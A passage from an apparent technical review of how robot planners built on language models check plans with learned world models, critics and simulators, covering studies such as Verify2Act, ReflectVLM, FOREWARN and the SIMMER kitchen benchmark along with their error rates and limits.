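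*CriticJEPA* (2026) gives another reason for this division of labour. A world model with errors may still rank a few given plans correctly, but a search that keeps adjusting a plan to raise its predicted score can drift towards actions that score well only because the prediction is wrong.

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) combines a vision-language model as planner with a feature-based world model. A small robot arm with a camera works on a table with four coloured blocks, and can put a block into a bin, on top of another block, or to the left or right of one. The planner, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, writes three candidate plans from the camera image, the instruction and the actions so far.

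For each plan, the world model, V2A-WM, predicts the features after every step. Its design follows RLA-WM with two changes. It connects the words of a step, such as "red block", to the image patches that show the block, whereas RLA-WM squeezes the action into one summary. It also looks at several past frames, because a block almost disappears from view when the gripper closes around it. A second network, the critic, then judges the predictions:

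1. After each imagined step, the critic scores how plausibly the new state follows from the previous one. It rejects the plan if this consistency score is below 0.5 or if its own uncertainty is too high.
2. After the last step, it estimates the probability that the goal holds.
3. It combines the two numbers as α × goal probability + (1 − α) × average consistency, where α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.
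4. If the best plan scores at least 0.5, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, GPT-4o receives the best plan so far and proposes new ones.

GPT-4o can revise its plans at most twice. If the critic still accepts none, the robot carries out the best unverified plan. The check ranks plans but cannot prevent the robot from acting, so an operator who wants the robot to stop after repeated rejections would have to change this rule.

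Under the weighted sum, a plan can also pass despite a low goal probability. With an illustrative α of 0.5, a plan with a goal probability of 0.3 and an average consistency of 0.95 scores 0.625 and passes. With a product, as in Text2Motion, it would score 0.285 and fail.

### A world model that learned from a simulator

Eze and Crick trained the world model and the critic on 20,000 episodes from a digital twin of the table, with no recordings from the real arm. The twin contains no robot. It simulates each step by moving the block to its target with a small random error and letting it settle. V2A-WM could therefore learn that a badly placed block falls over, but its training data had no examples of a gripper missing or dropping a block.

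V2A-WM is also poorly suited to showing how often something goes wrong, because it generates z in a single step from random noise. During training, the network receives mixtures of noise and the true z and learns the direction from the noise to z. Pure noise contains no information about which outcome occurred, so the best direction from there leads to the average of all possible outcomes. In theory, the single step therefore brings back the averaging that flow matching was supposed to avoid. Eze and Crick found no measurable benefit from using two or four steps, which suggests that the outcomes in their tests were predictable enough for this not to matter.

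Before each check on the robot, another program estimates the positions of the blocks and the camera from the camera image. The world model then receives a computer rendering of the estimated scene instead of the photograph. A simulator could use the same positions to test the plan directly. Eze and Crick did not include a simulator among the verifiers they compared, so their trial does not show that the learned model is a better choice for blocks on a table. The learned model's advantage should be greater with objects that are hard to simulate, such as cloth or a bag of crisps.

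### Fewer wrong plans, or fewer dropped blocks?

The robot attempted six tasks ten times each with four methods. Three tasks were to clear blocks into the bin, two were to place a block to the left or right of another, and one was to stack blocks. All four methods used GPT-4o as the planner and the same skills. One replaced V2A-WM with RLA-WM. Another followed ReflectVLM, an earlier system that gives the planner images from a diffusion model. The planner-only method carried out GPT-4o's first plan. Planning success means the executed plan would have reached the goal if every skill had worked.

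| | Verify2Act | RLA-WM | Planner alone | Image diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 83.3% (50 of 60) | 61.7% (37) | 53.3% (32) | 46.7% (28) |
| Planning success | 100% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Planning failures | 0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Execution failures | 16.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Skills that succeeded | 82.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Planning time per call | 24.0 s | 28.4 s | 3.4 s | 30.0 s |

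Verify2Act completed 18 more tasks than the planner alone. Correcting wrong plans can explain only a few of these, because GPT-4o's first plan was already right in 56 of the 60 episodes. If the other four had also been right, and the arm had carried them out as reliably as the rest, the planner alone would have completed about two more tasks. Even the improvement from 56 to 60 correct plans is weak evidence that Verify2Act produces better plans, because two equally good methods would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about one time in eight.

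Most of the gain came from fewer execution failures. When the plan was correct, the arm completed 83% of episodes with Verify2Act and about 57% with the planner alone. The planner-only column of the published results contains an error. Its success rate is 53.3% and its two failure rates total 50%, which corresponds to 62 episodes (32 successes, 4 planning failures and 26 execution failures), although the robot attempted only 60. The other three columns add up correctly, and a correction of two episodes would not change the pattern.

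The same skills failed less often after the check, even though it does not model grasping. The verifier may have selected plans that were easier to carry out. V2A-WM's training included small placement errors, so it could have learned to favor placements that tolerate them. That might help explain the gain in stacking, where success rose from 40% to 80%. It is a less convincing explanation for the bin tasks, where a small placement error should matter little, yet success rose from 40% to 90% in one and from 20% to 60% in another.

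Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation. If every episode were independent, a gap as wide as 83% to 57% would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. But episodes on one arm are not fully independent, because the camera can shift, the motors can heat up, and an operator can place the blocks slightly differently on another day. Eze and Crick do not report whether they alternated between the methods, and an operator judged success.

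The image-diffusion method gives a rough idea of how much such conditions might matter. It had the same planning success as the planner alone, but 61.5% of its skills succeeded, compared with 69.2% for the planner alone. The two methods may have chosen different correct plans, but the gap suggests that part of Verify2Act's 13-point lead in skill success is also unrelated to verification. Running the same plans repeatedly, in random order, would show how large that part is.

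### What the critic's verdicts were worth

Eze and Crick also tested how well the world models rank plans, without moving the arm. For 42 real scenes, they simulated every valid plan to find which ones reached the goal, then had each world model and its critic rank the plans. With the fitted drawing as input, V2A-WM put a correct plan first in 97.6% of scenes, against 71.4% for RLA-WM and about 6% for random choice. With the raw camera image, V2A-WM did so in 71.4% of scenes and RLA-WM in 23.8%. This is better evidence for the world model than the robot trial, because gripper errors cannot affect it, but the simulator supplied the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with a simulation of each scene.

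On the robot, the critic accepted every plan that Verify2Act carried out, so the rule about unverified plans never applied. With RLA-WM, the critic had never accepted 38% of the executed plans. These succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the accepted plans, so the critic's verdicts were poor predictors of success. Since 95% of the plans were correct, at least a third of the executed plans were correct but never accepted.

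The check made each planning call about seven times longer and lengthened the average episode from 81 to 109 seconds. The predictions probably account for little of the added time. In simulation, Eze and Crick measured 0.08 seconds for one V2A-WM rollout and 5.1 seconds for one with image diffusion. Fitting the blocks to the camera image took several seconds.

The results are closer in simulation. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot has to complete five instructions in a row, Verify2Act completed all five in 75% of sequences, compared with 70% for GPT-4o alone. It was slightly less likely to complete at least three (88% against 91%) or at least four (82% against 83%). It averaged 4.43 completed instructions per sequence, against 4.40 for GPT-4o alone. Eze and Crick call these results supporting rather than conclusive. The clearer benefit on CALVIN was that Verify2Act asked GPT-4o for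 far fewer revisions than the image-diffusion system did (15 against 444).

In a harder simulated task, the robot had to pick nuts out of clutter and fit them in place. GPT-4o alone succeeded in 17% of episodes, the image-diffusion system in 55% and Verify2Act in 58%. Checking plans clearly helped here, where the planner was usually wrong. Verify2Act's feature prediction was much faster than image diffusion in this test, but 61.8% of the plans it accepted succeeded, compared with 78.9% of those accepted with image diffusion.

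### Showing the planner its own future

In Verify2Act, a small specialised network judges the predicted outcome. Other systems give that job to a language model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes Video Language Planning as a typical early example of this approach. In that system, vision-language models propose steps and estimate the value of the results, while a video generator predicts the result of each step.

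Feng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Planning*, tested ReflectVLM on simulated assembly tasks with interlocking pieces that fit into a board only in a certain order. The planner was LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision-language model from 2023, which they trained further on examples from an expert program. It proposes an action, a diffusion model draws the result, and this repeats for several steps. The planner then receives pictures of the goal, the current state and the imagined final state, along with its own proposed plan, and outputs the action that the robot will take. In one case, the planner first proposed picking up a purple brick, but chose a yellow one after the imagined picture showed little progress.

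| Version, after three rounds of further training | Success on 100 new tasks | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| no reflection in training or use | 77.8% | not reported |
| reflection in training only | 82.2% | 0.45 s |
| reflection on diffusion images | 82.4% | 11.10 s |
| reflection on simulator images | 85.4% | 6.05 s |

Before these rounds of training, the planner had succeeded on 47.8% of the tasks, so most of the improvement came from training. Looking at diffusion images before acting added only 0.2 points and took about 25 times as long. After two rounds of training, looking at them had lowered success from 76.0% to 75.8%. Correct images from the simulator added 3.2 points after the third round, so errors in the diffusion images probably limited their benefit. Feng and colleagues had also included a few examples from the test tasks in the diffusion model's training data, which makes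 its result, if anything, too favourable.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the extra tasks solved through reflection were complex and required the planner to remove pieces and start again. They also report that OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, solved only 15 of the 100 tasks without special training. That result dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence of what planners can do in late 2026.

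### Can a language model read the prediction?

An accurate prediction is useful only if the judge can interpret it. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian et al., 2025) tested this with a robot arm that had to pick up a cup or a bag of crisps. GPT-4o had to describe what the robot would do from pictures generated by a world model, and it was right for 36% of the cup attempts and 33% of the bag attempts. With the real pictures, it was right for 61% and 43%. So even with a perfect world model, GPT-4o would have been wrong about the details of many grasps.

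Wu and colleagues fed the world model's features directly into Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and trained it to describe the predicted outcome in words, such as whether the gripper held the cup by the handle. The descriptions were 87% accurate for the cup and 75% for the bag. In the full system, FOREWARN, a robot controller proposes arm movements, a program reduces them to six options, the world model predicts the result of each, and Llama describes the results and chooses one. These movements are more detailed than the steps of a plan.

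The comparison also included a classifier that labelled each predicted outcome as success or failure without using language. In the tests with new wording, Wu and colleagues changed what counted as a good grasp. For example, they said the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot should hold the rim.

| Success on the physical arm | Cup | Bag | Fork into bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar wording: no check | 30% | 20% | 10% |
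| familiar wording: classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| familiar wording: FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| new wording: no check | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| new wording: classifier | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| new wording: FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The language model had no advantage over the classifier with familiar wording, but it helped when the instructions changed, because the classifier had learned one fixed definition of success and could not interpret the new request. There were few trials, but the gap was wide. FOREWARN took 3.7 seconds per decision, including 0.1 seconds for the world model.

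Newer vision-language models still struggle to see small differences. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, showed models pairs of images from eight simulated kitchen tasks and asked which was closer to the goal. Google's Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, reached 93.6% after training on successful and failed attempts by the same robot controller. When it was trained only on successes, its accuracy at telling a failed attempt from a successful one was 26% lower.

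Sudhakar and colleagues then used the trained critic to choose among a controller's proposed actions. A video model predicted the result of each action, the critic compared the results in pairs, and the robot carried out the action with the most votes. The average success rate improved by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation, much less than the gain in accuracy. Like a feasibility filter, the critic can only select from the actions it is given.

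### Deciding when to look ahead

Planners could also call a world model only when they need it, but general-purpose models may not call it at the right times. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on vision-language models that had access to a world model in a range of tasks, including questions about images. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and access to the world model sometimes lowered performance by up to 5%.

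Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ₀-VLA*, use a fixed rule to decide when to check a plan with a world model. Their robots perform tasks of up to 12 minutes, such as cleaning a room or making tea. When the planner gives high probabilities to the words of its next step, the robot carries out the step immediately. When the probabilities are low, the planner writes several alternatives, a world model generates an image of the scene after each one, and a value model scores the images. The program then extends the best few sequences. Cai and colleagues report that more searching helped the planner choose the next step more accurately and real robots complete more tasks.

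The rule depends on the planner being unsure when it is wrong. A planner that confidently tells a one-armed robot to pick up the mug before opening the fridge would skip the search. The last stage also weakens the system as a verifier. After the search, another language model reads the best sequences and writes the step the robot will take. If that step was not among the candidates, the robot carries it out without the world model having predicted its result. ReflectVLM has the same gap, because its planner can change the action after seeing the imagined picture, and the robot takes the new action without another prediction.

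## What happens when the check itself is wrong?

A verifier can accept a plan that the robot cannot carry out (a false acceptance) or reject a plan that would have worked (a false rejection). The damage from each kind of mistake depends on how often the planner is wrong.

### How many accepted plans are still impossible

Suppose a check passes 10% of impossible plans and rejects 10% of possible ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals from each of three planners.

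| Impossible proposals | Accepted plans | Impossible among the accepted | Rejected plans | Possible among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 740 | 20 (2.7%) | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 90% | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1%) |
| 5% | 860 | 5 (0.6%) | 140 | 95 (68%) |

If p is the share of impossible proposals, a the rate of false acceptance and r the rate of false rejection, then

share of accepted plans that are impossible = a × p / [a × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)]

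With a poor planner, half of the plans that pass are still impossible. With a good one, the check rejects 45 bad plans and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of the rejected plans were fine. That may be worthwhile if a failed attempt breaks something and a rejection only means the planner has to try again. GPT-4o's first plans in the Verify2Act trial were wrong in 4 of 60 episodes, so the last row is plausible.

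Now suppose the planner in the second row can retry, submitting up to five independent plans, and the robot carries out the first one that passes the check. The chance that the robot receives an impossible plan rises from 9% to about 31%. Its chance of receiving a possible plan rises by the same amount.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested Cosmos Policy, a released world model that predicts future images and scores how likely the actions are to succeed. They altered successful robot demonstrations partway through, for example by weakening the grip, and ran each altered version in a simulator to see whether it failed. With a cut-off score of 0.5, the model rated 79% of the failing sequences as successes and 30.5% of the successful ones as failures. If a verifier had these error rates and 20% of the proposed plans were impossible, 22% of the accepted plans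 would be impossible, so the robot would do no worse without the check.

Further training on the altered sequences, both failed and successful, cut false acceptances to 30% but raised false rejections to 38%. If 20% of proposals were impossible, as before, 11% of accepted plans would be impossible. The improvement varied across four separate training runs, with false acceptances averaging 38%. On another set of tasks, the original model accepted only 2.5% of the failures, but it also rejected 99.7% of the successes. When Xu, Hu and colleagues used a repaired model to pick the best of several actions, they found no statistically significant benefit.

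### Models that expect success

Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts because researchers tend to discard failed ones. A model trained on them can predict a good outcome from the scene alone, giving little weight to the action. *ProWorld* (2026) calls it "interaction hallucination" when a predicted video shows a gripper missing an object and the object rising anyway.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 versions of video world models actions that should fail, such as releasing an object too early. The share of predictions that showed a failure ranged from 12.8% to 87.2% across versions. In the DreamDojo family, the larger version did worse, with 12.8% at 14 billion parameters compared with 48.7% at 2 billion. Further training, mostly on successful demonstrations, raised the smaller version's completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but its failure score fell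 to 23.1%.

In *MiraBench*, Yang and colleagues assumed that their altered actions would fail and did not run them. Xu, Hu and colleagues used the same types of alteration at several strengths, and in one set of simulated tasks 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Some of the successes predicted in *MiraBench* may therefore have been correct. The bias toward predicting success also appeared with a physical arm moving a cup, where Xu, Hu and colleagues confirmed every failure by running it. A model trained only on successes predicted an outcome closer to success in 27 of 30 failing cases, compared with 10 after training that included failures.

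Collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can cause damage. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead alter successful actions and reward the video-prediction model when its video follows the altered action and looks physically plausible. This requires no recording of the real outcome, but the training is only as good as the programs that give the rewards.

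### Why a longer search can produce a worse plan

A program that searches for the highest score finds both good plans and plans that the model scores too highly. Suppose one bad plan in a hundred gets a near-perfect score by mistake. Among three bad candidates, the chance of at least one such plan is 3%. Among 100 it is 63%, and among 1,000 it is almost certain. If the overrated plan scores above every good plan, the program selects it.

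In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how success changed during a search by running the best plan after every round. In one task, a simulated agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. Each round, the cross-entropy method tried 300 action sequences in DINO-WM and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted distance to the goal. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance kept shrinking. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of the 122 problems that the search had solved at some point.

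Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The large loss in the door task was traced to incorrect position data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The world model learned both rates, and the search settled on overly large movements that exploited the contradiction. After further training with corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%.

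Good and bad plans had similar predicted distances to the goal, and the imagined final states of the bad plans looked like ordinary training data, so the plans could not be told apart by these predictions. Limiting the actions to the range seen in training helped in the door task but lowered success in two others. Tian and colleagues got better results by training a small separate network to estimate the movement between two consecutive predicted states. They penalized plans whose specified movements differed from these estimates. This raised success in the door task to 76% and added 0.2% to planning time. It did not help reliably in tasks where the search rarely lost solutions, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

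These tests did not use language models, and a planner that writes three plans has few chances to produce one that the check overrates. But Text2Motion makes 100,000 rollouts for one list of skills, and a planner that revises its plan until the verifier accepts it is also searching, though slowly.

### How errors grow with the length of the plan

In a rollout, each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Let ε be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and let L be the factor by which a step can enlarge an error that is already there. After H steps the error is at most

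ε × (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same expression for the rough rate at which errors grow. If L is exactly 1, the errors add up to H × ε. The table shows an example in which each step adds an error of 1 millimetre.

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

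Dropping a ball into a bowl shrinks errors because the sides guide the ball to the middle, but pushing a box at one corner enlarges them because a small offset turns the box and the next push lands further off. Accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor guide to accuracy over a long plan unless the developer also knows whether the plan's steps shrink or enlarge errors.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows prediction errors growing in two learned models of a four-legged robot. Both models predicted each joint's angle to within about 2 degrees for the first 32 steps, the length of the rollouts they had trained on. By step 96, the robot had collapsed in one model's predictions. The other model, which had trained on rollouts whose length depended on its uncertainty, was still within about 5 degrees after 160 steps. Each step is a brief moment of movement,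 so a plan with ten skills could contain hundreds of them.

Keeping rollouts short is a common way to limit accumulated prediction error, but short rollouts can lead to poor plans even when every prediction is correct. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a program looked five steps ahead and chose the actions predicted to bring a robot arm closest to a target. Even when the real simulator made the predictions, which removed any prediction error, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Once the target lies beyond the predicted steps, good and poor sequences of actions get similar scores, so the scores are a poor guide to which is better. When the learned model predicted all the way to the target, it could still rank an expert's actions above altered versions of them thirty steps ahead. For that model, stopping too early did more harm than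 the accumulated error.

### Where the errors come from

A program that checks plans can apply every rule correctly and still accept an impossible plan if it starts from a wrong description of the room. That description usually comes from cameras.

Suppose a robot has to put a pot on a burner where a kettle is sitting. If the robot's map omits the kettle, the simulated burner is free and the plan passes. If the map still contains a kettle that someone has since removed, the check rejects a good plan. A wrong label can also make the check reject a good plan, because the label determines which skills apply. Even when an object is labeled correctly, its position matters. V2A-WM ranked a correct plan first in 71% of scenes from the raw camera image and in 98% after a program fitted the scene to that image.

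Friction is harder to see than position. If a robot slowly pushes a box of width w at height h, and its weight is evenly spread, the box tips instead of sliding when

h > w / (2μ)

where μ is the friction coefficient between box and table. For a carton 8 centimetres wide, the limit is 13 centimetres if μ is 0.3 and 8 centimetres if μ is 0.5. A simulator that uses 0.3 would approve a push at 10 centimetres, and on a table where the true value is 0.5 the carton would fall over. The mass cancels out of this formula, so a wrong mass would not change the verdict here, but it could when the check has to determine whether the gripper can lift the carton.

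Affordance scores are calibrated if skills with a score of 0.9 succeed nine times in ten. Ahn and colleagues attributed 35% of SayCan's errors to the affordance scores when it used FLAN as its language model. A small overestimate matters more when a program multiplies the scores of a plan's steps. Five skills with scores of 0.95 give a predicted success rate of 77%, but if each succeeds 85% of the time, the plan works only 44% of the time.

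Learned models also go wrong in scenes unlike their training data. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that predicts video of what its own actions will do. In 19 of 20 failures reviewed in familiar scenes, the prediction had correctly shown the failure, such as a block that the gripper never released. A verifier that looked at these predictions could have stopped the robot. In scenes with changed surroundings, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene. Either the predicted events did not happen, or the robot reached for the wrong object and the prediction showed it doing so. In many of these cases, a verifier would have had little evidence that the plan would fail.

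### How well simulated results match real ones

Most recent comparisons between simulators and real robots test controllers that turn camera images directly into movement. Researchers run several controllers on a robot and in a simulator and compare the success rates. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 whenever the paired rates fall exactly on a rising straight line, even if the simulator's rates are far from the robot's.

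In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after given movements. They tested eight versions of a controller on five tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the 8-second videos. The project also included tests with altered scenes, and in total it involved more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. For the best version, it also predicted that new objects to handle would lower the success rate most and extra toys on the table would lower it least. Its predictions across these conditions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates. It was still weak at simulating contact with small objects, and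 in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Physics simulators can have the same bias. *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically, reports these success rates for three controllers:

| Task | | π₀ | π₀.₅ | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stack dishware | real robot | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| | simulator | 34% | 64% | 0% |
| store a marker | real robot | 48% | 60% | 32% |
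| | simulator | 4% | 20% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.88 and 0.92, and the simulator never ranked two controllers in the wrong order. Yet if each simulated run had decided whether the matching real attempt could go ahead, it would have blocked about two thirds of π₀'s successful stacking attempts. A high correlation helps someone choose between controllers, but a verifier has to be right about a single plan in a particular kitchen. Liu and colleagues compared single plans, which is closer to what a verifier needs, and found that 89 of 100 simulated outcomes matched the real ones.

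The gap is smaller in some other work. In *DREAM* (2026), which also rebuilds the real scene, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 and simulated success rates close to the real ones. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave slightly higher rates than the real robot. For a plan check, rates that are too low suggest false rejections, and rates that are too high suggest false acceptances.

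Some benchmarks test whether predicted events are physically accurate. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined videos by five leading generators of scenes in which physics matters, and found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the videos filmed from outside the action and 93.5% of those from a first-person view. Some of these errors would not change the verdict on a plan. For example, a wobbling shadow does not affect whether a cup ends up in the sink. Automated judging of such videos is also unreliable. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos, but only 64.6% of questions about the physics. A verifier that passes a predicted video to a language model can therefore fail by predicting the wrong events or by misinterpreting the video.

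### Estimating doubt and asking a person

A verifier can output an uncertainty estimate along with its verdict. Several models can be trained and their disagreement treated as a warning, as Text2Motion does with its eight value functions. In the door task, Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five world models disagreed. Success rose from 39% to 61%, less than the 76% they reached by comparing movements. Models trained on the same wrong positions can agree on a wrong answer, which probably limited the gain. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate how reliable each short piece of predicted video is, using earlier predictions and recordings of what happened.

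An uncertain robot can also ask a person, as in KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). Suppose a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model writes several possible next steps as lettered options and gives each letter a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold, which it sets with a statistical method called conformal prediction. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

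The threshold comes from tasks with known answers. To keep the right option at least 90% of the time, the designers could take 99 such tasks, list the probability the model gave the right option in each, and use the tenth lowest as the threshold. If the model is often unsure of the right answer, the threshold drops, more options pass, and the robot asks for help more often, which takes more of people's time. The 90% still holds on average as long as new tasks resemble the 99. The rule in τ₀-VLA also uses the planner's probabilities, but it doesn't check them against known answers.

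KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step, so a robot can correctly choose the plastic bowl and still drop it. An engineer could similarly use plans with known outcomes to set the cut-off for a feasibility check. However, a search would undermine the result, because the plans it selects are no longer typical of those used to set the cut-off. When a person is asked for help with rejected plans, they also have to review the ones the check rejected wrongly. In the third row of the first table, two out of three rejected plans have nothing wrong with them, so a person who reviewed every rejection might soon approve them without looking.

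### Checking again while the robot works

New camera images can correct a prediction that has drifted away from the real room. In the door task, the standard procedure stops the search after ten rounds, before the search goes wrong, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it has ended up. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second raised the total to 88%. With the check that compares movements, the first plan solved 66% and a second raised the total to 89%, so in this task planning again from new images helped much more than a better verifier.

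Replanning from new observations helps less when the planner cannot predict far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, it raised success on distant goals only from 23% to 30%. Predicting as far as the goal raised success to 47%, and using nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

Agia monitors the controller as well as the scene. One monitor checks whether the controller's planned movements are consistent from one moment to the next, because inconsistency can show that it is behaving erratically. A vision-language model separately checks whether the task is making progress, because a controller can also fail while moving smoothly, for example by repeating a useless movement. Neither monitor needs recordings of failures.

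Like replanning after a failure, rechecking helps only with mistakes that the robot can see and undo. If the verifier wrongly approves a push that sends a glass over the edge of the counter, the next camera image comes too late to prevent the fall.

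## Do the checks reduce physically impossible plans?

An imperfect check is still useful if it reduces the number of impossible plans that reach the robot. Measuring this requires running the same planner with and without the check, because a better planner also makes fewer mistakes. Several trials described earlier did this. Affordance scores raised PaLM's planning success in the mock kitchen from 67% to 84%, and PerceptTwin's feedback raised GPT-5's success from 24% to 88%. In the trial by Eze and Crick, GPT-4o's plans were already right 93% of the time, so the check had little to correct. In most of the larger comparisons from 2026, which used longer tasks, checks against written rules removed the great majority of impossible steps, but the remaining plans sometimes had other faults.

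### A hundred recipes in a symbolic kitchen

SIMMER, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, contains 100 recipes from wikiHow and Instructables, with an average of 26.6 actions and 31.5 objects per recipe. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions of the actions and objects, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The planner receives a description of the dish, the definitions with their preconditions, and a reminder that the robot can hold only one object at a time.

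The line-by-line checker, which Lu and colleagues call the executor, records an immediate failure if a precondition is false, for example when the robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge.

A contaminated cutting board is a latent failure. Suppose the robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then slices salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every precondition holds, so no step fails. But the executor marks any surface that raw meat touches as contaminated, along with any food that touches the surface afterwards, and after the last step it finds the mark on the salad. Cooking would remove the mark, but a salad stays raw, so Lu and colleagues count this failure as irreversible. Forgetting to salt a soup is reversible, because the robot can still add the salt later.

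The final scan also reports uncooked or unwashed food. According to the published pseudocode, the executor applies an action's effects even when a precondition is false, so one plan can produce several immediate failures where a real robot would have stopped at the first. The pseudocode doesn't test whether the finished dish matches the recipe, so the cake without baking powder could pass. An error-free plan in SIMMER has none of the listed faults but may still be infeasible.

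In March 2026, Lu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Without help, the share of plans with at least one failure ranged from 83% to 100% across the models, and the share with an immediate failure ranged from 66% to 99%. The most common immediate failures came from ignoring the robot's physical limits, such as reaching for an egg while holding a bowl, even though the prompt stated this limit. The most common latent failures involved contamination. Other latent failures included cracking unwashed eggs and leaving the oven on.

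### Feedback after every simulated step

Lu and colleagues also compared several planning methods using GPT-5.4. In ReAct, the language model alternates between writing its reasoning and proposing an action, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Inner Monologue also gives the model results as it plans. The executor supplied the results for both methods. The other methods in the table produced the whole plan without feedback from the executor.

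| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner alone | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ProgPrompt (plan written as a program) | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| examples of latent failures in the prompt | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Self-Refine (model reviews its own draft) | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| predicting each change of state | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
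| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

ReAct removed nearly all immediate failures, but a smaller share of its plans was error-free than when the planner worked alone. The executor rejects an attempt to pick something up with a full hand but gives no warning when the robot reuses a dirty board. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions the model added while replanning created more chances for latent failures.

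The feedback came while the executor simulated the plan. A robot with an equally accurate simulator could run this feedback loop before moving, then carry out the finished sequence. Without a simulator, it would have to discover each impossible step by attempting it.

Two other methods produced no error-free plans. LLM+P asks a language model to translate the task into PDDL for a classical planner. It failed at the planner stage on all 100 recipes, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the translation missing constraints that the recipes leave unstated. This is stronger evidence against the translation than against classical search, because the comparison did not include a classical planner working from the hand-corrected definitions. RAP uses a language model to predict the results of possible actions and runs a tree search over them. After 50 rounds of search, it had only two or three valid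 steps per recipe, when about 25 were needed.

### Asking the planner to predict the state

The most successful method, which Lu and colleagues call counterfactual foresight simulation, used a longer prompt and no simulator. Before writing each step, the model has to work out what the robot is holding, where it is, and which containers are open. It then checks the step's preconditions, predicts its effects, looks for food hazards, and revises the step if it finds a problem. The language model acts as its own world model, and no outside program corrects its wrong predictions.

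In one example, GPT-5.4's ordinary plan was to handle raw bacon and then touch the bread with unwashed hands, with the stove left on. With the longer prompt, the model planned to handle the bread and cheese before the bacon and to switch off the stove before serving.

Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately. With only the state-tracking instructions, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at 1.13. With only the safety checks, latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.55, and immediate failures barely changed, at 1.57. Tracking the state of the robot's hand evidently does not help the model avoid latent hazards such as bacterial contamination.

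The gains varied widely between models:

| Planner | Error-free plans | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% → 54% | 1.75 → 0.47 | 1.11 → 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% → 52% | 2.64 → 0.54 | 1.06 → 0.30 |
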